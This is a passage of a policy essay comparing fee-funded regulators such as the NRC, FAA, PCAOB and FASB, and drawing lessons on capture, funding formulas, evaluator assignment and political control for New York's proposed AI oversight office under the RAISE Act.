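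The NRC gains little from a slow review, even though it bills applicants by the hour. Congress sets the agency's budget, and annual fees cover what the hourly charges don't, so an extra $10 million billed to one applicant mostly means $10 million less for other companies to pay. The common criticism that hourly billing rewards the NRC for being slow is therefore only partly right. But the agency also loses little when a review is slow, while the applicant pays for the delay.

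The fees may not be a firm's largest expense. NuScale, which designed a small reactor, said it spent more than $500 million preparing its application to the NRC. A lower hourly fee doesn't reduce the amount of evidence the regulator requires.

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress cut the hourly rate that the NRC charges developers of advanced reactors for certain work. Since October 2025, they have paid less than half the full rate for that work. The reduced rate was at first $148, compared with a full rate of $318, according to Nuclear News' *NRC cuts fees by 50 percent for advanced reactor applicants* (2025). The reduced rate is now $154. Taxpayers make up much of the difference. By the end of November 2025, the NRC had completed 30 of the 36 actions it was tracking under the Act, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025).

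In June 2026 the NRC (2026) also announced fixed caps on many of its service fees. The caps carry out an executive order of May 2025, which required the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Once a review reaches its cap, the NRC can't charge the applicant for more hours and must pay for them from other funds. Delay now hurts the regulator, much as it does at the FDA. If this makes reviewers hurry at the end, researchers may never be able to prove it, because there will be too few reactors to compare.

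The FDA and the NRC both get more than three-quarters of the relevant budget from companies that cannot choose another regulator, yet critics say the FDA moves too fast and the NRC too slowly. So the share of a regulator's budget that comes from industry is a poor guide to how lenient it will be.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gets most of its money from taxes on air travel and from general taxes, and it doesn't charge aircraft manufacturers a levy. If industry funding were the main source of industry influence, Boeing should have had little influence over the FAA.

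But the FAA depended on Boeing for labor and knowledge. Certifying an airliner takes a huge amount of testing and calculation, and the FAA has long let manufacturers do part of this work on its behalf. At Boeing, a unit of about 1,500 employees did it. They represented the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries, and an FAA office of around 45 people oversaw them. By November 2016 the FAA had handed 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

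The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about this result. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn didn't know about the change, and they let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. False sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

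In September 2020, a House of Representatives committee reported that its investigation had found several cases in which Boeing employees who represented the FAA failed to pass on important safety information. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on other safety questions after Boeing objected.

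The silence about MCAS was closer to deception than to capture, because the agency couldn't give in to Boeing over a simulator test it never heard about. Agency managers siding with the company against their own experts was much closer to capture. Neither failure required Boeing to pay the regulator.

A levy might even have helped the FAA do more of its own certification work. In March 2019 its acting head told the Senate that doing all of it would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress wasn't going to provide that much, but fees from manufacturers could have paid for at least some more engineers. In 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegating the work to manufacturers' employees but didn't end the practice, and the FAA still relies on them.

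### What carries over to AI

The deadline findings don't yet apply in New York, because DIGIT doesn't decide whether a company may release a model. They would apply to Hassabis's plan for testing models before release, which allows 30 days, a tenth of the time the FDA gives itself to review a standard drug. AI developers will probably push harder than drug companies for a short review, since a rival may overtake a new model within months, while a drug's patent lasts for years.

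The effect of a 30-day deadline would depend heavily on whether an AI developer could release its model once the deadline passed. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. If an AI developer could go ahead without a decision, testers with an unexplained result would have to object on weak evidence or allow the release. Mistakes would also be harder to undo than with drugs, because pharmacies can stop selling a dangerous drug, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public and people have copied them.

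Negotiation could be more one-sided than it is at the FDA. Drug companies bargain through trade associations, which have to reconcile the interests of many members. Half a dozen AI developers could each send their own people, some of whom would know more about testing models than the regulator's officials. New York has avoided this so far because the RAISE Act's levy has no expiry date and DIGIT doesn't have to agree on performance goals with developers to collect it.

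The NRC's problem with cost mostly wouldn't arise in AI regulation. At $337 an hour, a 10,000-hour evaluation of a frontier model would cost $3.4 million, which any large developer could easily afford. Developers would care much more about the delay. The NRC's experience is still a reason not to charge for early conversations, because an AI regulator would want developers to call as soon as they saw something odd in a model still in training.

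The 737 MAX is the closest parallel, and it is less encouraging than Amodei's comparison with aircraft certification. Like Boeing, AI developers do most of the important testing themselves. The FDA at least receives detailed clinical trial data that its statisticians can reanalyze, while DIGIT will mostly receive summaries. A summary could leave out an internal test that went as badly as Boeing's simulator session, and the way New York funds DIGIT would not help the office find it.

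## Which safeguards protect a fee-funded regulator, and does New York have them?

American accounting is a useful source of safeguards because the profession once paid for its own oversight, and that went badly. Until 2002, a private body called the Public Oversight Board monitored the firms that audit listed companies. In May 2000, when the board was preparing to review whether the largest firms obeyed the rules on independence from their clients, the profession's representatives announced that they would not pay for the review. The energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year.

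Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. The Act required companies to fund both the PCAOB and the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting rules.

### A compulsory levy with a formula

A compulsory levy keeps companies from withholding money from a regulator whose decisions they dislike, and setting each company's share by formula keeps them from haggling over it or offering extra in return for favors. In 2001 the foundation behind the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes the accounting rules used in most countries outside the United States, asked Enron for $500,000 over five years. According to an email from Enron's auditor that Senate investigators later released, the company was inclined to pay but wanted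 to know whether the money would buy it any access.

Under the formula in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021), a listed company's share of the cost is

F × Mᵢ / M,

where F is the total due from listed companies, Mᵢ is this company's average market value over the previous year, and M is the combined market value of all the companies that pay. Ho (2026), in *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*, puts the PCAOB's total from listed companies at $280.3 million for 2026. A company with 1% of the combined value would therefore owe roughly $2.8 million. Companies worth less than $75 million generally pay nothing, according to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*. Brokers and dealers pay another $25.7 million.

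Most of the PCAOB's fee money comes from the clients of the audit firms it inspects, although the law firm Parker Poe's note *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* describes the fees as charges on auditors. The audit firms themselves pay very little, so a firm that resents an inspection has almost no money to withhold from the PCAOB.

Because of the levy, the profession can no longer stop a review by refusing to pay for it, as it did in 2000. But the formula only sets each payer's share, and somebody still has to decide the total.

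### A budget that the payers don't set

If companies can bargain over a regulator's budget, they can also bargain over its work, as drug companies do with the FDA. The PCAOB avoids this by proposing its own budget, which the SEC must approve, so it depends on the SEC instead of the companies.

The SEC has lately used that power to shrink the PCAOB. The board's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026. It plans to spend $350 million in 2027, if the SEC agrees, about 12% less than in 2025 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The board expected its staff to fall from 864 to 817 by the end of 2026 (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). SEC Chair Paul Atkins has said that the fee "functions as a tax" (King & Spalding, 2026, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget*) and considers the cuts a matter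 of fiscal discipline.

The cuts may be justified, but they show that a levy does little to guarantee a regulator's funding. They also reduced the PCAOB chair's pay from roughly $670,000 to about $323,000. The ability to offer high pay is one of the main arguments for giving AI oversight to a private body, but a supervisor that approves the body's budget could take that advantage away in a year.

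The White House budget office applies the government's automatic spending cuts to the PCAOB, even though the board's money comes from a levy on companies. In 2026 the board had to hold back 5.7% of its budget, or $20.6 million. But it could spend the $22.8 million held back in 2025, so the rule delayed spending more than it reduced it.

Thomas proposes that the law set a minimum and a maximum levy for an AI regulator, as percentages of spending on computing power. If that spending were $500 billion a year and the limits were 0.01% and 0.05%, the regulator's annual budget would be between $50 million and $250 million. A minimum would stop a hostile supervisor from defunding the regulator. It would also protect the funding of a regulator that did its job badly, so the supervisor would need another way to punish failure.

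### Less reliance on one payer

The Office of Thrift Supervision got more than a tenth of its fees from Washington Mutual and was lenient with it. The international ethics code for accountants addresses a similar problem. When one listed client supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two consecutive years, another accountant must review the audit before the firm issues its opinion. After five such years, the firm generally has to give up the client.

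A 15% limit on each company's share could not work for a levy on six AI developers, because together they would cover at most 90% of the bill. A looser limit is possible but shifts the cost to smaller companies. If the six invented developers shared their $12 million bill by revenue, the two largest would pay $8 million and $3 million. With a 30% limit, each of these two would pay $3.6 million, and the combined bill for the other four would rise from $1 million to $4.8 million.

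Thomas would instead charge the companies that provide computing power, much as the PCAOB charges auditors' clients. The providers would pass the cost on to everyone who uses computing power, but a few of them, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, would still pay most of the levy directly. These companies could lobby against it just as the developers could, and Google is itself a frontier developer.

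New York needs such a limit less than the Office of Thrift Supervision did, because developers can't easily switch to another regulator and pay their fees there, and the legislature sets DIGIT's budget.

### Evaluators that the regulator assigns

When a company chooses its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to report good news. Assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and rechecking their measurements made auditors of Gujarat's factories report far more honestly.

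In May 2010, the US Senate voted for a similar idea, a board that would assign credit-rating agencies to new securities. The final law only told the SEC to study the idea and act on it unless it found something better. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never created the board, so there is no evidence of how well assignment would work in a large financial market.

The PCAOB uses a weaker remedy. It inspects a sample of audits, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux tested the effect of inspection by comparing auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom the PCAOB could not inspect because their governments barred its inspectors. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more willing to warn that a client might fail or that its financial controls were weak. Inspection therefore seems to improve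 audits even when the client pays, although countries that admit American inspectors may differ from the others in ways that affect audits.

The PCAOB has proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

AI evaluators need access to models as well as money. In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy therefore propose one multiyear agreement that covers both, including access to models that a developer uses only internally. A developer could then no longer punish a critical evaluator by quietly withholding its next model. They suggest institutions such as RAND, which has long experience of classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which specializes in civil rights.

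A regulator can assign evaluators only if it has several to choose from, and few can evaluate AI models. If it excluded everyone who had recently worked for the developer being evaluated, it might find nobody left who could test for deception. Assigned evaluators also have to please the regulator, and a regulator that wants to avoid conflict could keep choosing the most lenient one. Random assignment would reduce that risk, but only if several evaluators were qualified.

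### Who pays for the standards

An honest evaluator can still approve a dangerous model if the standard is weak. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would therefore use no industry money to write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Developers would instead pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks.

They don't say where the neutral money would come from. Taxpayers are the obvious source, but then the legislature could cut the budget. Charitable foundations could pay, though some of the largest donors to AI safety made their fortunes in technology or have invested in developers. Standards also depend on the testing tools available. If developers fund good tools for measuring hacking but not deception, a standard on deception will have to rely on poor ones.

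FASB doesn't meet this strict test, because the companies that follow its rules also pay for it. Congress made these payments compulsory to give it an "independent, stable source of funding" (Federal Register, 2014). The fees now cover a little over half of its budget, which CFO Dive puts at $55.3 million. They fell 11% in 2026, from $32.8 million the year before.

A dispute over stock options gives some idea of how much compulsory funding helped. In the early 1990s FASB, which then relied on donations and sales of its publications, wanted companies to count the options they gave employees as an expense. Technology companies opposed this because it would reduce their reported profits. In 1994 the Senate voted 88–9 to urge FASB to stop, and FASB settled for having companies disclose the cost in a footnote to their accounts. Ten years later, with compulsory funding, it tried again. The House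 voted 312–111 to weaken the rule, but FASB adopted it anyway. The Enron scandal had also made lawmakers and investors much less sympathetic to flattering accounts, so the change in funding doesn't fully explain the different outcome.

Gadinis thinks the same approach would suit AI. Developers already publish safety frameworks and test reports, and some have elaborate internal reviews. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive use since 2019, and after one review it refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But no independent party checks whether a company followed its own procedures. Gadinis wants a written standard that all frontier developers must satisfy and a corps of auditors to verify that they do.

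His model is the IASB. The accounting profession set up its predecessor in 1973 and ran it, in his words, as "a club" for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognize its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the new board's members became full-time, gave up their positions at firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over the appointment of the foundation's trustees, who appoint the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

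The IASB's safeguards are a good answer to the worry that a standard-writer will favor a former employer or a donor. They are weaker on funding, because the IASB's foundation can't tax anyone and still relies partly on contributions, some of them from the large accounting firms. A board for AI would do better to copy FASB's compulsory fee.

Deciding what the AI standard would contain is harder. Accountants disagree about how to value an asset, but they know what a balance sheet is for and can usually find out later whether it was wrong. Gadinis would base the standard on what developers already do. That would produce a usable standard quickly, but it might also make their current practices, including the lax ones, the official definition of safety.

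### Limits on changing sides

Officials who hope to work for a company they oversee have a reason to go easy on it, but also a reason to impress future employers by being good at their jobs, and researchers have found evidence of both.

Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers who handled accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. Those who later moved to private law firms had generally won tougher outcomes for the SEC than those who didn't. Lawyers who left for firms that defend clients against the SEC, and those based in Washington, showed some signs of leniency. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that state bank examiners were, if anything, stricter in states where they often moved into finance.

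Two other studies suggest the opposite. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and that the extra leniency led to lower-quality patents. Jess Cornaggia and colleagues (2016) studied credit analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. Before moving, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings but not those of other companies.

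These findings are fairly consistent with each other. The prospect of a job somewhere in the industry may encourage regulators to be skilled and even tough, while the prospect of a job at one company encourages them to be lenient towards that company. An SEC lawyer can impress hundreds of law firms by winning a case against another firm's client. An AI specialist at a regulator supervises all of the perhaps half a dozen companies that pay top AI salaries. The evidence on patent examiners and credit analysts is therefore probably a better guide to AI regulation than the evidence on SEC lawyers.

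Employees of a regulator who move to a company they oversaw, or hope to, can leak confidential information as well as be lenient. In 2015 the audit firm KPMG hired a PCAOB official who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Another PCAOB employee, who wanted a job at KPMG, leaked later lists, and KPMG staff used them to improve the paperwork before inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 over this and over cheating on internal training exams. An AI evaluator who took secret test questions to a developer could do more damage, because the developer could train its next model to pass.

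A waiting period before an official may join a developer would reduce both risks but make the official's job less attractive. A researcher who had to stay out of the industry for two years might find most of their knowledge out of date. A regulator could pay people during the waiting period, as some financial firms do, though that is expensive when good engineers cost $1 million a year. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would combine conflict-of-interest rules with scholarships and stable careers, so that evaluators don't treat the work as a step toward a job at a frontier developer.

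Restrictions on recruiting from industry are even harder to justify, because people learn the work there. FASB's next chair, Hillary Salo, is a former partner at KPMG, according to *Financial Accounting Foundation Names Next Chair of FASB* (2026). The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent his career at another large audit firm, EY. An AI regulator that refused to hire former employees of developers would struggle to find anyone who had trained a frontier model. Keeping new staff away from decisions about their former employers and making them sell their shares would be more practical.

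### Published decisions

A regulator that must publish its decisions and reasons can't be lenient in complete secrecy. If the Office of Thrift Supervision had published its hundreds of criticisms of Washington Mutual, depositors and lawmakers could have asked why it didn't act on them, but their questions might also have started a run on the bank.

The PCAOB publishes only some of what it finds. Its inspection reports describe faulty audits without naming the clients. Criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls stay secret for a year, and permanently if the firm fixes the problems. This gives firms a strong reason to fix them, but the public may wait a long time to learn about the problems that remain. The PCAOB first released such criticisms of one of the four largest firms, Deloitte, in October 2011, four years after the 2007 inspections they concerned.

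A similar rule could work for AI. A developer with a flaw in its defenses would have a fixed period to repair it before the regulator said anything publicly, and the regulator could always leave out details that would help an attacker. Removing names would protect developers much less than it protects audit clients, because readers could often guess which of six companies had released a certain kind of model in May.

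The office's decisions not to act would be the most useful ones to publish. Lawsuits and fines become public anyway, but the public doesn't find out when the office accepts a late report or a vague explanation.

### Control by politicians

A president could tell an AI regulator to spare a friendly developer or pursue a critical one. The Center for American Progress argues that the White House already has unprecedented and dangerous authority over frontier models.

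Independent funding gives only limited protection from politicians. On 12 March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of a House subcommittee demanded that FASB relax the rules that required banks to report steep losses on mortgage securities, and threatened to legislate if it didn't. FASB eased the rules three weeks later. Congress could still take away its authority even though its fees were secure.

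For decades Congress protected many federal commissions from the president by giving members fixed terms and allowing dismissal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without giving any such reason. He told her that her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and she sued.

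In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it. The Court considered all of the FTC's rulemaking, judging of cases and suing of companies to be executive work. It also overruled what remained of a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection.

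The decision concerned only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now likely remove the members of dozens of similar commissions without cause too. The main exception is the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection in a separate ruling that day because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". Gadinis reads the decision as exempting only the Federal Reserve, which goes slightly further than the Court did, but he is almost certainly right that an AI regulator that could fine developers or block their models would not be exempt.

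Congress might still be able to protect the officials of a body that only tested models and published the results, because the Court left open the possibility of protecting officials who exercise no executive power. Nobody has tested how broadly that would apply, but it gives Congress a reason to separate testing from enforcement.

Fee funding doesn't protect a regulator's officials from dismissal. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation is funded by premiums from banks, but Gargano (2026), in *New Supreme Court ruling creates streamlined path for President Trump*, lists it among the agencies the ruling directly affects. New leaders of such an agency take over its income as well as its powers.

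The PCAOB shows what can happen when a fee-funded regulator's members can be dismissed at will. Its members answer to the SEC, which has had that power since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling. The previous chair resigned in July 2025 at the request of SEC chair Paul Atkins, and the SEC later replaced four of the five members. The law firm Parker Poe, which notes that a new administration often changes the board, expected gentler inspections and fewer enforcement actions. In August 2026 the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Companies kept paying the levy that funds the PCAOB throughout this period.

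This should worry supporters of a private AI regulator, because the PCAOB is formally a private nonprofit corporation. Thomas's version would be safer in one respect. Its board would choose and remove its own members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years, whereas the SEC appoints the PCAOB's members.

Congress could also make a federal AI regulator harder for a president to control, even without limiting dismissals. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring Senate approval for more officials, a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. But a president could dismiss the minority members and leave their seats empty. The regulator then could not act at all, which would suit a developer that wanted no regulation.

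### New York's safeguards

*Trump v. Slaughter* interprets the federal Constitution and doesn't apply to New York's officials. The RAISE Act and the state's general laws contain some of the safeguards, but few that deal with expertise.

| Safeguard | In New York? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory levy | Present | A large developer must pay its share to operate in the state |
| Formula for each share | Undecided | The Act says "pro rata" but not in proportion to what |
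| Budget that the payers don't set | Present | The legislature votes the money |
| Limit on reliance on one payer | Undecided | The Act has none, but DFS might put one in its formula |
| Evaluators that the regulator assigns and pays | Absent | Developers choose any outside evaluators themselves |
| Standards written without industry money | Absent | Developers write their own frameworks, and their levy pays for DIGIT's rules |
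| Limits on changing sides | Present | The state's ethics law restricts former employees |
| Published decisions | Present for penalties, absent for most other decisions | DIGIT need not publish its reasons for taking no action |
| Protection from dismissal | Absent | The superintendent serves at the governor's pleasure |

New York's ethics law offers only limited protection. For two years after leaving, the Public Officers Law bars former state employees from appearing before their old agency or taking pay for work on matters before it. The ban is for life on matters they personally handled. But a DIGIT analyst could join a developer's safety team the following week, knowing which explanations DIGIT tends to accept, as long as the new job didn't involve matters before DFS. The law might also not cover the people DIGIT is most likely to hire for testing, because outside consultants are generally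 not state employees.

New York's administrative procedure law requires agencies to keep a public index of their final decisions in formal hearings, which should include DIGIT's fines for failing to register. Beyond that, the New York State Senate's text requires DIGIT to publish little more than a list of registered developers and, from 2028, the anonymized annual report. Without a new law, DIGIT could also publish a short, nonconfidential notice whenever it closes an inquiry or gives a developer more time.

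DFS can settle the two undecided points when it writes the levy formula. The legislature would have to create a system of assigned evaluators, because DIGIT has no clear power to make a developer admit one. The legislature would also have to change the law to protect DIGIT's leaders from a governor who wanted to attract AI companies to the state. Members of New York's Public Service Commission, which oversees electricity and gas companies and charges them for the cost, already have more of that protection because they serve six-year terms.
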